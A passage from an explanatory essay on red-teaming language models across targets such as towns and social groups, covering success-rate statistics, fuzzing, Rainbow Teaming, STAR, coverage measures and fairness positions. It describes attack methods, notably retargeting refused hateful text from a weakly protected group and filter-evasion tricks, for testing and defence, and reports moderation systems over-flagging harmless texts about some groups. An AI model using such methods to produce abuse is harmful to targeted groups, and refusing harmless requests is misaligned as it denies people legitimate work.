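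| Attack and model | Versions | Mean | Best | Union coverage | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, Mistral-7B | 3 | 59% | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Revision, Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 67% | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7% | 52% | 85% | 96% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% | 64% |

(The revision figures are for three rounds.) Union coverage is well above the best single version in every row, which supports the case for reporting it. Much of the gap comes from making more attempts. Maple and colleagues attribute it to the versions breaking different prompts, but coverage never exceeds what independent attempts would produce, and for Llama it is far lower, so the successes tend to fall on the same prompts. A union coverage figure therefore means little without the number of attempts.

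The same measures also work when the target varies. For the 40 towns, variant sensitivity is 0.93, a sign that the 2.95% mean describes none of the towns. Union coverage becomes the share of templates that produce a harmful answer for at least one target. From Khorramrouz and Levy's counts, it is at most 63.5% for Llama 3.1 70B across 21 nationalities, and lower if some of the replies that weren't full refusals contained nothing harmful.

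Maple and colleagues discuss the objection that the highest success rate is the right one to report, since an attacker can achieve it. When the target is what varies, this is true for an attacker who already knows a target for which the safety training is weak. Other attackers must search for one, and the effort required depends on how many such targets there are and how weak the training is for each, so the full list of success rates is more informative.

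The highest measured rate also tends to be an overestimate, because the target with that rate usually ranks first partly by chance. If the true compliance rate is 2.95% for each of 40 towns and a tester asks about each one 20 times, there is a 56% chance that the model will comply three or more times for at least one town, giving that town a measured rate of at least 15%. A report should give the worst target's rate from a fresh set of attempts.

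### Reaching a protected target through a weak one

Someone who wants text about one well-protected town could still make use of the weakly protected ones by retargeting, which means getting the model to write about a weakly protected town and then adapt that text to the protected one. Khorramrouz and Levy tested retargeting on Llama 3.1 70B, using only templates for which the model had refused at least one group and complied for another of the same kind, such as two religious groups. They then asked the model to adapt its text about the second group to the first.

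Two annotators judged 500 of the results. One counted 94.1% as successful and the other 84.9%, for an average of 89.5%. They agreed on 86.8% of the cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.31. The low kappa is less worrying here because both annotators said "success" most of the time. They would agree on about 81% of cases by chance, so even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Their figures imply that both saw a success in about 83% of the cases and at least one did in about 96%.

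In the disagreements that Khorramrouz and Levy examined, the model had changed the group but had also made the text milder, for instance by turning a mocking joke into gentle teasing, and the annotators differed on whether that still counted. The study didn't measure severity, so nobody knows how much less harmful the average text became.

The published abstract by Khorramrouz and Levy gives a success rate of about 89%, but this covers only refusals where the model had already complied for some other group, rather than all refusals. For 292 of the 800 templates, Llama refused every nationality, so there was no text about one nationality to adapt to another. The experiment tested one 2024 model in a single run.

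Two comparisons are missing. One is resending the refused request unchanged, since some refusals may have been chance and a second attempt might have succeeded without a new target. The other is asking the model to adapt hateful text from elsewhere. If it does that just as readily, an attacker doesn't need to find a weakly protected target, because the internet has plenty of hateful text to start from.

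Even with those doubts, the effect could be large. An attacker can request the text for a weakly protected town, then ask the model to adapt it to a well-protected one. This succeeds with probability r × 40%, where r is the chance that the model adapts the text when asked. If r is 89.5%, the attempt succeeds about 36% of the time, compared with 1% for a direct request. A developer who measured only direct requests would underestimate the model's risk to the well-protected town by a factor of about 36.

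### What carries over, and swapping the name by hand

Retargeting is useful to an attacker when the text doesn't depend on details specific to its first target, as with an insulting verse about a town or a fake review that calls a restaurant dirty. The experiment's templates are generic, so they suit retargeting.

An attacker can't reuse an output by swapping the name if the output depends on facts about the target. A believable accusation that a club's treasurer stole money needs the right names, dates and sums, and those for another club's treasurer are no help. A flaw in one company's software is no use against another company unless both use the same program. Editing a name can't turn a clone of one person's voice into another's, so when ElevenLabs blocked some politicians' voices, the clips it allowed of other politicians were no substitute.

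Many texts fall in between. Abuse of one group often relies on stereotypes that make no sense for another, so adapting it means replacing them. One example from Khorramrouz and Levy is an invented news report that blames a religion for global conflicts. The model replaced a concept from the first religion with one from the second and gave the invented expert a more fitting surname. This takes more than search-and-replace, but most people who would want such a text could do it themselves.

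For a single generic verse, it hardly matters whether the model agrees to change the name, because a person can do it in a few seconds with a text editor. Refusing to retarget would lower r for the model but leave it at 100% for someone using a text editor. An attacker could therefore get generic abuse for any town at the weakest town's rate, 40%, however reliably the model refuses to insult the intended target by name.

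A safeguard against generic abuse therefore has to act when the model first writes the text, whichever target the request names. Training the model to protect the two weak towns as well as it protects the rest would protect all 40 from this attack, whereas extra training on the other 38 would not help. A filter that looks for particular names in the output would also fail, because the attacker adds the name that matters only after the text has left the service. By then, only the site where someone posts the text can still act.

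Refusing to retarget a text is still worthwhile when adapting it takes substantial work. Someone who wants a thousand versions, each with different stereotypes or in a different language, saves a great deal of time if a model writes them. A model also saves the person work when it supplies facts about the new target that they would otherwise have to look up. In those cases, the rewriting request is a harmful request about the new target, and it gives the model both the text and the target's name.

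## How do testers search systematically across targets?

Like an attacker, a tester doesn't know in advance which targets are weak. But the tester also has to show which targets the search covered and how reliable the results are. Software engineers have worked on similar problems for decades. Metamorphic testing looks for pairs of inputs whose results should match but don't, fuzzing makes new inputs by altering old ones, and coverage measures track what a test has reached. Testers can apply all of these methods to targets, but most published tools for language models vary the wording and the type of harm and leave the target to chance.

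### Testing without a correct answer

A simple software test compares a program's output with the right answer, which the tester may not know. Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a program that calculates cosines. Since cos(x) = cos(2π − x), a tester who doesn't know the cosine of x can still run the program on both angles, and if the outputs differ, the program has a bug. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of the 1998 report that proposed the method, describes how to build each new test from one the program has apparently passed, to catch errors the earlier test missed.

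For a chatbot, refusing a harmful request is an apparent pass. The tester asks for an insulting verse about Town A, records whether the model refuses, changes only the town, and records the verdict again. If v(t, e) is the verdict on template t with target e, the relation to check is

v(t, Town A) = v(t, Town B)

Khorramrouz and Levy's counterfactual pairs are in effect tests of this relation. The relation assumes that the name doesn't affect whether the model should comply, which is reasonable when the targets are two towns.

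The relation also holds if the model insults both towns, so a tester needs a separate limit on the compliance rate. If the verdicts differ, the relation doesn't show which one is wrong.

Replies can also differ by chance. A model that refuses 90% of the time, whichever town the request names, will refuse one request and comply with the other in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). *Physiognomy Revisited* found that a GPT model sometimes refused and sometimes carried out the same image request. For chatbots, the relation therefore has to compare refusal rates over many replies.

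Several of the relations that Reddy and colleagues tested on Llama 3 and GPT-4 swap a demographic attribute, for example by changing a male nurse to a female one. But the requests are harmless, and the relations compare the sentiment and tone of the replies, not whether the model refused. One relation is plausible but flawed. It requires the tone to stay the same when a request for a software engineer's job description is changed to specify an engineer "of Hispanic descent". A model would be right to point out the problem with hiring by ethnicity, but doing so would break the relation.

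An earlier project, *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), applied the method to moderation software. The researchers examined 2,000 real messages and found 121 toxic ones that their writers had altered to get past a filter. The most common trick, used in 36.4% of the altered messages, was to replace a word with one that sounds like it. The researchers turned the writers' tricks into eleven relations. Six alter characters (such as replacing a letter with an asterisk), four alter words, and one surrounds the toxic text with harmless sentences. The software should still label the text as toxic after any of these changes, but error rates reached 83.9% for Google's service, 82.5% for Huawei's and 51% for Baidu's.

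None of the eleven relations changes the target. Wang and colleagues required the altered text to mean the same as the original, which rules out replacing Town A with Town B. A target swap changes the meaning but is supposed to keep the text equally harmful. A service could therefore pass all eleven tests and still miss most abuse aimed at a group that the original messages rarely mentioned.

### Fuzzing

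A fuzzer is a program that finds bugs by feeding altered inputs to other software. It changes part of a working input, runs the software on the result, and keeps the altered version if it made the software do something new. It then makes further changes to the inputs it kept. Saving partial progress this way helps when a crash requires several unlikely steps, because the fuzzer doesn't have to find them all at once.

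Coverage-guided fuzzing usually counts an input as new if it reaches a part of the program's code that no earlier input reached. A language model runs practically the same code for every prompt, so testers have to define "new" differently, and their definition determines whether the search ever tries a second target. If a new town counts as new, the fuzzer will work through the whole list, but if only a new style of wording counts, it can keep rewording requests about Town A indefinitely.

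*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, evolutionary search, which keeps the inputs that come closest to causing a failure. Each test begins as a list of features, such as a topic, a tone and a type of spelling error, which a language model turns into a prompt. The search starts with 20 random lists. It then repeatedly selects the lists whose prompts drew the worst replies, swaps features between them and changes a few at random. In tests of chatbot safety and of in-car assistants, one of them BMW's, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as simpler methods.

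If the target were one of the features, such a search could do well when a model complies with many harmful requests aimed at the same town, because later tests would reuse the town's name after each success. It would be much less useful for a failure that needs one exact combination of town, request and framing, since similar combinations score no better than others. Mitra (2026) ran into this problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*. No strategy scored above 0.4 out of 1, the score for an ambiguous reply, so the search had no successes to build on.

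Tools that avoid duplicates can also hinder target substitution. Sorokin and colleagues discard a prompt if its measured similarity to another exceeds 0.8. Two requests that differ only in the name of a town would probably exceed that threshold, so the filter would discard one of them, and the tester would lose the comparison they need most.

### How many combinations are enough?

If a tester has 40 targets, 20 requests and 10 framings (such as a plain question or a scene in a play), testing every combination takes 40 × 20 × 10 = 8,000 cases. With pairwise testing, the tester covers every pair of values at least once, hoping that most failures depend on no more than two of the choices. There are 800 pairs of target and request, and each case contains only one of them, so the tester needs at least 800 cases.

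That number, 800, is also enough to cover every pair. Testers can number the targets from 0 to 39, the requests from 0 to 19 and the framings from 0 to 9, then combine every target i with every request j, using framing (i + j) mod 10, the last digit of their sum. Each target appears with every framing twice, and each request appears with every framing four times. The reduction grows with more variables. Testing in five languages would raise the full number of cases to 40,000, but 800 can still cover every pair.

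What this design misses depends on what causes the failure. Suppose Town C has a weakness that makes the model comply 40% of the time, but only under certain conditions:

| The weakness appears with | Cases that can reveal it | Chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| any request and framing | 20 | over 99.9% |
| one particular framing | 2 | 64% |
| one particular request | 1 | 40% |
| one particular request in one particular framing | 1 or none | 4% |

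The last figure is low because the design includes only a tenth of the 8,000 three-way combinations, and even then the model refuses 60% of the time. So a tester can try every pair and still miss a weakness in one of them.

Pairwise coverage also misses any variable that the tester left out. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) crosses 14 safety categories with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, giving 420 combinations, and its tool can cover them all or sample them pairwise. The tool found nearly twice as many unsafe replies as an existing set of prompts of the same size. But the target isn't one of its variables. Hate speech is a single category, so a test could cover it completely with prompts about only one group.

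A large category can also hide a gap. In an older safety dataset that Ugarte and colleagues examined, only one of 839 drug-related entries mentioned fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths.

Combining several tests doesn't necessarily close such gaps. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) studied tests for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. They described each attack by nine properties with two possible values each, which gives 144 possible pairs of values from different properties. Nine benchmarks together left about 19 of these pairs (13%) untested. When the researchers altered 40 existing cases to fill in missing combinations, some of the new attacks succeeded where the originals had failed.

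Combining identities adds more variables. *GenFair* (2025), a method for finding unfair treatment, acknowledges that it may miss rare combinations such as an elderly, nonbinary immigrant with a low income. A pairwise test could easily include all six pairs of these four attributes without ever putting the four together.

### One prompt per cell

Another way to keep a search from getting stuck is to give it a grid to fill. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, use an archive with ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. To improve the archive, the system

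1. picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell to write for, favoring cells whose prompts work poorly
2. has a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's category and style
3. discards the result if its wording is too close to the original
4. sends it to the model under test
5. has another language model compare the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt drew, and keeps the prompt with the more harmful reply.

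After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The method did worse when it ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch, and also when it only rewrote prompts within their own cells. An attack that works for one kind of harm is evidently a useful starting point for another.

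All social groups share one category, "Violence and Hate", so a failure specific to one group can stay hidden in a filled cell. Suppose the role-play cell for hate contains a successful prompt about Town A. If the model would also insult Town C, a prompt about Town C enters the archive only if it draws a worse reply than the existing one, and the search concentrates on other cells once this one is filled. The finished archive would look the same whether the model insults one town or all 40. The rule against similar wording probably makes this worse, since prompts that differ only in the town are nearly identical.

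An archive can have other axes. In a second experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the ten risk categories with 100 specific harmful behaviors. A tester could also use 40 towns as one axis and ten attack styles as the other, which would make 400 cells. The archive would show which towns had at least one successful prompt, but not how often the model complies with requests aimed at each town, because it keeps only the best prompt found for each cell.

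Later systems haven't added the target as an axis. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train models to write attacks and test those attacks on systems up to GPT-5-Chat, but their axes are again risk category and attack style. Their "Hate" category covers eleven characteristics, from race and caste to disability and serious disease. They note that the method would work with other axes. Mitra's axes are strategy, encoding (ways of disguising text, such as a simple cipher) and length, and the search filled 36 of the 216 cells. Every prompt contains the same vague request for help with something harmful, which avoids handling dangerous material but means the results contain no information about targets.

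Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sort prompts into "species" by similarity instead of using a grid. Over ten runs of 2,000 attempts per version, the strongest prompts became less diverse in every version, and having more species didn't reliably prevent this. Their first similarity measure compares overall meaning, so it would probably put requests about two towns in the same species. The second, which checks whether each prompt implies the other, produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics, although it should separate the towns because insulting one doesn't imply insulting the other.

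### Putting the target in the instructions

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, makes the target an explicit variable. The researchers gave human red-teamers instructions from a template with up to five blanks: the rule to break, how aggressively to attack, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the red-teamer's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. The groups were defined by race, gender or both. In January 2024, the 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed company model, averaging about 16 turns each.

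STAR's instructions changed what people tested. In a comparison of about 4,000 conversations from each project, roughly 25% of STAR's were mainly about gender or racial bias against women. The share was about 4% in an earlier Anthropic project and 1% in a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, both of which gave testers more freedom. This doesn't show that STAR has broader coverage overall.

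Two people rated each conversation. If their ratings were far apart, a third read their reasons and gave another rating. The raters usually belonged to the group under attack, but Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from outsiders. Group members judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper gives 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The table also lists 41% for each of the two rules, which can't average to either number. The gap may therefore be anywhere from 4 to 15 percentage points. Only the gap for hate speech was statistically significant on its own.

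The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any single race or gender. But a statistical model that included combinations of race and gender fit the results better than one that treated them separately (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). The tested model was more likely to produce such content about some groups of non-White women, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. A tester who tried races and genders only one at a time would have missed this pattern. Khorramrouz and Levy found that combining identities did not easily get around refusals, but they used single requests and different models.

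Red-teamers in STAR chose their own topics and arguments, so the wording varied, and someone attacking one group may have tried harder or found a better approach. Assigning the groups at random prevents any group from systematically getting the more skilled red-teamers, but people may still attack different groups in different ways. The need for raters from each group also limited coverage. Weidinger and colleagues couldn't recruit as many nonbinary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they had planned, so these groups got fewer tests.

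### Coverage inside the model

A tester with access to a model's internals can measure novelty there. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a model's neurons (its basic computing units) that at least one test prompt activates above a set threshold. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this and four related measures on four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters.

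They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts. Adding 500 paraphrases of those prompts raised neuron coverage in the models' attention layers by an average of 3.2%, while adding 500 jailbreak prompts raised it by 15.2%. So the measure distinguished jailbreaks from paraphrases of existing prompts. In the other main type of layer, though, the jailbreaks raised coverage by only 3.0%.

A different measure, which counts distinct patterns among the most active neurons, rose by 33% in both cases because the set of prompts had grown by exactly a third and nearly every prompt had its own pattern. By that measure, 40 versions of a request, each naming a different town, would count as 40 discoveries even if the model treated them identically.

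Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, look only at internal activity related to harm. From a model's responses to 100 harmful prompts, they extract the 64 directions along which its internal state varies most. Three of their six measures track how well a test activates individual directions, and three track combinations. On three models with about seven billion parameters, they added different kinds of prompts to a set of plainly worded harmful ones. Averaged over the six measures on one benchmark, coverage rose by

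- 0.8% with harmless prompts
- 1.7% with rephrased versions of the same harmful prompts
- 5.8% with other harmful prompts
- 7.7% with successful jailbreaks.

The harmless prompts raised the older neuron measures by 21.6%, so those measures would have rewarded a tester for padding the set.

Wei and colleagues designed their coverage measures to ignore near-synonyms, which could be a disadvantage when testing targets. If the model represents Town A and Town B in much the same way, changing the town adds almost no coverage, yet the model may still refuse one request and accept the other. A tool that used these measures to remove redundant tests could then remove the test that exposes the weakness. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens with target swaps.

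High coverage doesn't prove that a model is safe, because coverage is calculated from the model's internal state as it reads a prompt, not from its answer. A model that obeyed every harmful request could score as high as one that refused them all. Coverage can also reach its maximum too early. With the Qwen model, the plain harmful prompts activated 99% of the directions and practically every pair of them before anyone added a jailbreak. The 64 directions come from the 100 prompts that the tester chose, so if none of those prompts mentions a certain group, the measure may be unable to detect that the group is missing from the test.

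### Dividing a fixed budget

A tester with a fixed number of requests has to choose between trying new targets and retesting suspicious ones. In the earlier example of 40 invented towns, the compliance rate is 1% for 38 towns and 40% for the other two. Splitting 2,000 requests evenly gives each town 50, which is far more than the tester needs to notice the two weak towns and leaves none for towns that aren't on the list.

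Testers do better to start with a small first pass. The 800-case pairwise design gives each town 20 different requests. If the tester marks a town as suspicious when the model complies at least twice, each weak town has a better than 99.9% chance of being marked, and each strong town has a 1.7% chance. The first pass should therefore mark both weak towns and, more often than not, no others.

The number of attempts per target in this pass depends on the lowest success rate worth detecting. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs about 3/p attempts, where p is the success rate. That is roughly 30 attempts for a rate of 10% and 300 for 1%. With 20 attempts and the two-success rule, testers would miss a town with a 10% rate 39% of the time.

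The tester can then send 200 requests about each suspicious town to estimate its compliance rate more precisely. If the model complied 8 times out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 22% to 61%, while 80 times out of 200 narrows it to between 33% and 47%. These figures use Wilson's method, which also works when the model never complies. If it refused all 20 requests about a town, the textbook formula would give a rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty, but Wilson's interval extends to 16%.

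With three suspicious towns, the first two steps use 1,400 requests. The remaining 600 are enough to try 30 new towns 20 times each. If one town in 20 is weak, there is a 79% chance that the new towns include at least one more weak one. Trying new towns is the better use of those requests for finding out whether any weak town exists, while repeats are better for measuring how weak a known one is. Even if all 40 towns in a first pass had looked strong, up to 7% of the towns on a longer list could still be weak (with 95% confidence). That limit holds only if the tester picked the 40 at random and the first pass catches nearly every weak town.

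Different requests are usually more informative than repeats of the same one. If a tester uses T randomly chosen templates r times each, the variance of the estimated rate for a town is

σ²_between / T + σ²_within / (T × r)

where the first term comes from differences between templates and the second from randomness in the replies. Suppose a town's 40% average comes from a model that complies 80% of the time with half of the templates and never with the rest. Twenty templates used once each give a standard error of 11 percentage points, but four templates used five times each give 21. Repeating one exact prompt makes sense when the tester wants to know about that particular combination.

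Testing many targets produces false alarms. If all 40 towns had the same rate and the tester ran a separate test on each, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.125% per town. A town with a true rate of 1% gets two or more successes in 20 attempts 1.7% of the time and three or more about 0.10% of the time, so a town would need at least three successes to meet the stricter threshold. Comparing every pair of towns would take 780 tests and an even stricter threshold.

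The first pass doesn't need to be that strict, since a false alarm there only leads to some extra requests. A common alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged towns. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 5% × (its rank) / 40, and flags every town up to that point. In the second pass, the tester can apply the Bonferroni correction to just the three suspicious towns, as long as the test uses only new replies. Weidinger and colleagues note that comparing combinations of categories also makes a study larger, because the number of conversations has to grow with the product of the numbers of categories, so they limited their combinations of race and gender.

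Collecting more replies doesn't correct a judge's consistent mistakes. If an AI judge tends to read mild jokes about one town as insults, 200 replies will only make the wrong rate look more precise. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend using several different judges and reporting results separately for each group. If the result for a town looks suspicious, a person should also read a sample of the replies before anyone reports a weakness.

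## When should the target change the answer?

The target should change the answer when it changes how much harm the request would do, whether the people affected have agreed to it, or whether it is legal. So a tester who confirms that a model treats two targets differently must still decide whether the difference is a fault. Khorramrouz and Levy count every refusal gap between groups as bias. That is reasonable for their templates, since a model shouldn't argue that any nationality is unfit for important jobs, but would be a bad rule for requests in general.

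### Four pairs of targets

| Pair | Harm | Consent | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire of a government or of a private citizen | Usually worse for the citizen | Officials accept criticism with the job | Human rights law strongly protects political criticism |
| A security test of one's own computer or of a stranger's | Falls on the stranger | Decides the case | Mostly follows consent |
| Abuse of a fictional people or of a real one | Only real people suffer, unless someone swaps the name | Doesn't arise | Protects real people |
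| Hostile text about a group under attack or about one living in peace | More likely and more severe for the first | No difference | Imminent danger can make incitement a crime |

A rude poem about a private citizen may be harassment, but not if that person requested it. In examples from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the model should comply when a "short and balding" user asks for a roast, but refuse to help a user taunt a schoolmate for being gay. The schoolmate hasn't consented, and the taunt also concerns a protected trait, so the two examples don't show whether consent or the trait matters more. Public officials keep some protection too, so the model should give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one.

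In security testing, only the owner of a system can accept the risk of damage to it. Anthropic allows users to test their own systems, and to test a company's systems through an authorized bug bounty program, in which the company invites outsiders to look for flaws. Permission therefore depends on both the requester and the target. A hospital's network, for example, is a proper target for the hospital's own testers and hardly anyone else. Security professionals who have permission can apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards.

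An insulting verse about an invented people can't hurt them, but anyone can replace their name with a real town's. A long story in which one invented kingdom despises another for reasons specific to the plot is much harder to reuse this way. OpenAI lets its models translate or paraphrase hateful text that a user supplies, provided the models add no new disallowed content. Changing an invented name to a real one arguably does add such content.

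A rumor that would be merely unpleasant elsewhere may help start a riot when the group it targets is already under attack. FORUM-ASIA (2019), a human rights organization, reports a warning by the UN's human rights chief that minorities in Pakistan and Sri Lanka were vulnerable to incited violence. The UN human rights office's *Rabat Plan of Action* (OHCHR, 2013) sets out six criteria for deciding when incitement to hatred is serious enough to be a crime. UN guidance on hate speech lists them as the context, the speaker, the speaker's intent, the content and form, the extent and magnitude, and the likelihood (including imminence) of action against the target group. Swapping one group for another can change the context and the likelihood of action even when the content stays the same.

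A higher risk for one group doesn't make abuse of another acceptable. Suppose a model should refuse whenever a text's expected harm exceeds its value, and an insulting verse has a value of 1. If the verse would do 20 units of harm to a group under attack and 5 to a group living in peace, the model should refuse both requests. The target changes the answer only for milder requests. If a joke with the same value would do 2 units of harm to the first group and 0.5 to the second, the model should refuse only the joke about the first group.

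### Four positions

One position is that a model should judge the content of a request and the user's intent, whichever group the request names. Developers then don't have to rank groups by how much protection they deserve, a ranking that would vary by country and soon go out of date. Anyone can also test the model by changing the group named in a request and comparing the answers. OpenAI's examples include protections for majorities as well as minorities. The model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, and it should leave "no white people" out of an ad for a roommate.

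Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the best reply in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks counted any difference in how groups were treated as a fault, and they wrote 16,000 questions of their own, half of which call for telling groups apart. Some of that half are factual, such as which religious group could more reasonably seek asylum from persecution in Mexico. Others depend on value judgments, such as the researchers' view that assuming a Muslim is a terrorist does more harm than assuming it of an atheist, because the first assumption matches a stereotype.

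Two of the models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to be unbiased usually made the models worse at telling groups apart. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in some occupation would say that neither sex was.

That is good evidence that ignoring groups leads to wrong answers about groups, but it is less relevant to harmful requests. Wang and colleagues argue that relative harm matters because moderators mostly decide how far to escalate a case, rather than simply whether to remove a post. But a chatbot that receives two requests for abuse can refuse both without ranking them.

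People who favor extra protection for groups at greater risk can accept this and still point to the milder requests, where the risk does change the answer. They can also point to the abuse minorities already receive. A UN Human Rights Council document with recommendations from a forum on minorities describes the "overwhelming scale" of hate speech against them on social media. On this view, the models that Khorramrouz and Levy tested were right to refuse so often when the target was Jews, Muslims or transgender people, and should have refused as often for everyone else.

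Training a model to be more cautious about requests aimed at vulnerable groups is difficult in practice. A minority in one country may be the majority in another, and the danger to a group can change in a week, much faster than developers retrain models. The model can also become cautious whenever the group is mentioned, and then it refuses harmless requests about the people it should be protecting.

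A third position is to follow the law's list of protected characteristics. Legislatures and courts chose the list in public, and users can look it up. OpenAI's roommate examples roughly fit this approach, since the model is allowed to write an ad that excludes parents but not one that excludes white people. Yet US housing law protects families with children in many situations, though it may not cover the choice of a roommate, so whether the two ads should be treated differently depends on which law the model follows.

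A more serious objection is that a model that followed national law everywhere would copy its failures. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) points out that hate speech has no universally agreed definition, that ambiguous hate speech laws are also used to suppress dissent, and that authorities often fail to prosecute incitement against marginalized groups. Criminal law also sets the wrong threshold for a chatbot. Its threshold is high because limits on free expression must remain an exception, according to a one-page summary of the Rabat test by OHCHR (2022). A company that declines to write an insult isn't punishing anyone for speaking, so it can reasonably refuse much that is legal.

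The last position, argued by the Oversight Board, is that models should protect political criticism equally, whichever government it concerns. The Board relies on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN Human Rights Committee interprets as ruling out laws that penalize criticism of the authorities. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should seek ways to honor such rights even when national law conflicts with them. The Board sent its requests from Australia, so when models more often refused to criticize restrictive governments, they extended those governments' restrictions to someone outside those governments' jurisdiction. The argument doesn't cover incitement to violence, which the Board says platforms should remove.

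A developer could reply that a protest flyer may get its author imprisoned in one country but not in another, so the target does change the harm. The covenant also binds states, not companies, and a company has to obey the law where it operates. But the danger is mainly to the user, who can decide whether to take that risk, so a model could write the flyer and add a warning. To address the legal problem, the Board cites social media companies that block a post only in the country that bans it. This keeps the restriction from spreading to other countries but doesn't help people in the country with the ban.

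### Conditional invariance

People who hold any of the four positions can agree that the answer should change only when the targets differ in a stated, relevant way. They disagree about what counts as relevant. Someone who wants models to ignore groups will accept very few differences as relevant, while someone who wants extra protection for groups at risk will also count current violence against a group.

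Let g(t, e) be the set of stated grounds that apply when template t names target e. The requirement is then

if g(t, e₁) = g(t, e₂), then |p(t, e₁) − p(t, e₂)| ≤ δ

where p is the probability that the model complies and δ is a small tolerance, such as two percentage points. In the examples below, Town C has suffered attacks this month, and nothing relevant separates Town A from Town B.

| Request | Town A | Town B | Town C | Assessment |
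|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the town's history | Answers | Answers | Refuses | A fault, because the attacks don't make the summary harmful |
| Joke about the town's drivers | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Acceptable if the developer has named current attacks as a ground for jokes |
| Write an insulting verse | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | A fault, because no ground separates A from B |

Developers could abuse this by inventing a ground for every gap someone finds. They should publish their grounds before testing, say which requests each ground affects, and apply each ground to every target that fits it. If current violence justifies extra caution, an unpopular group under attack should get as much caution as a popular one, and testers can check this by comparing the two. Like the metamorphic relation, the requirement needs a separate limit on the compliance rate for harmful requests.

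Models may meet such a requirement more easily if they first decide whether the group difference matters. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can often identify when a group difference matters but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether the group should affect the answer before answering. On the four sets of value judgments from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, this method beat every other method in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

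The score behind that result covers only questions that call for a distinction, and measures how often the model picks the right group. A model that always made a distinction could get a perfect score and still fail every question that calls for equal treatment. Wang and colleagues' second measure, which divides correct distinctions by the total of correct and unwarranted ones, would give that model only 0.5. Some of the "right" answers are also politically contested, such as whether to make an effort to recruit more Black college teachers. And giving the models the correct answer to the relevance question sometimes left their final decisions no better, or made them worse, so even a correct list of grounds doesn't guarantee correct answers.

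### Equal refusal can still be unfair

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests about each of two towns:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 of 900 | 82 of 980 |
| All requests refused | 10% | 10% |

The service refuses 90% of harmful requests about either town, and its overall refusal rates for the two towns also match. But it refuses 8.4% of harmless requests about Town B and 1.1% of those about Town A, so it is much more likely to refuse people who want to write about Town B's history or its football club.

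Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked for this kind of unfairness in five moderation systems. They collected about 568,000 texts, mostly online comments, along with plot summaries of films and television shows. They counted a summary as harmless if the show or film's age rating allowed young teenagers to watch. For each of nine broad groups, they divided the rate at which a system flagged harmless texts about the group by the rate at which it flagged all harmless texts. A ratio of 2 means the system wrongly flags texts about the group at twice the overall rate.

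Every system had a ratio well above 1 for at least one group, and the groups weren't always minorities. On the data meant to resemble AI-generated text, which included the plot summaries, OpenAI's system had its worst ratio, 5.05, for men. Claude, when given a moderation prompt that Anthropic had published, wrongly flagged about 25% of the harmless texts about men, compared with 8% overall.

The most consistent problem was wrong flags on harmless texts about religions other than Christianity. After controlling for length, slurs and other groups mentioned, such a text had 3.1 times the usual odds of a wrong flag from OpenAI's system, 3.8 times from the Claude filter and 5.4 times from Meta's Llama Guard (converted from the paper's regression coefficients). The reasons for the flags tended to follow stereotypes, such as self-harm for texts about disabled people and hate for texts about non-Christian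 religions.

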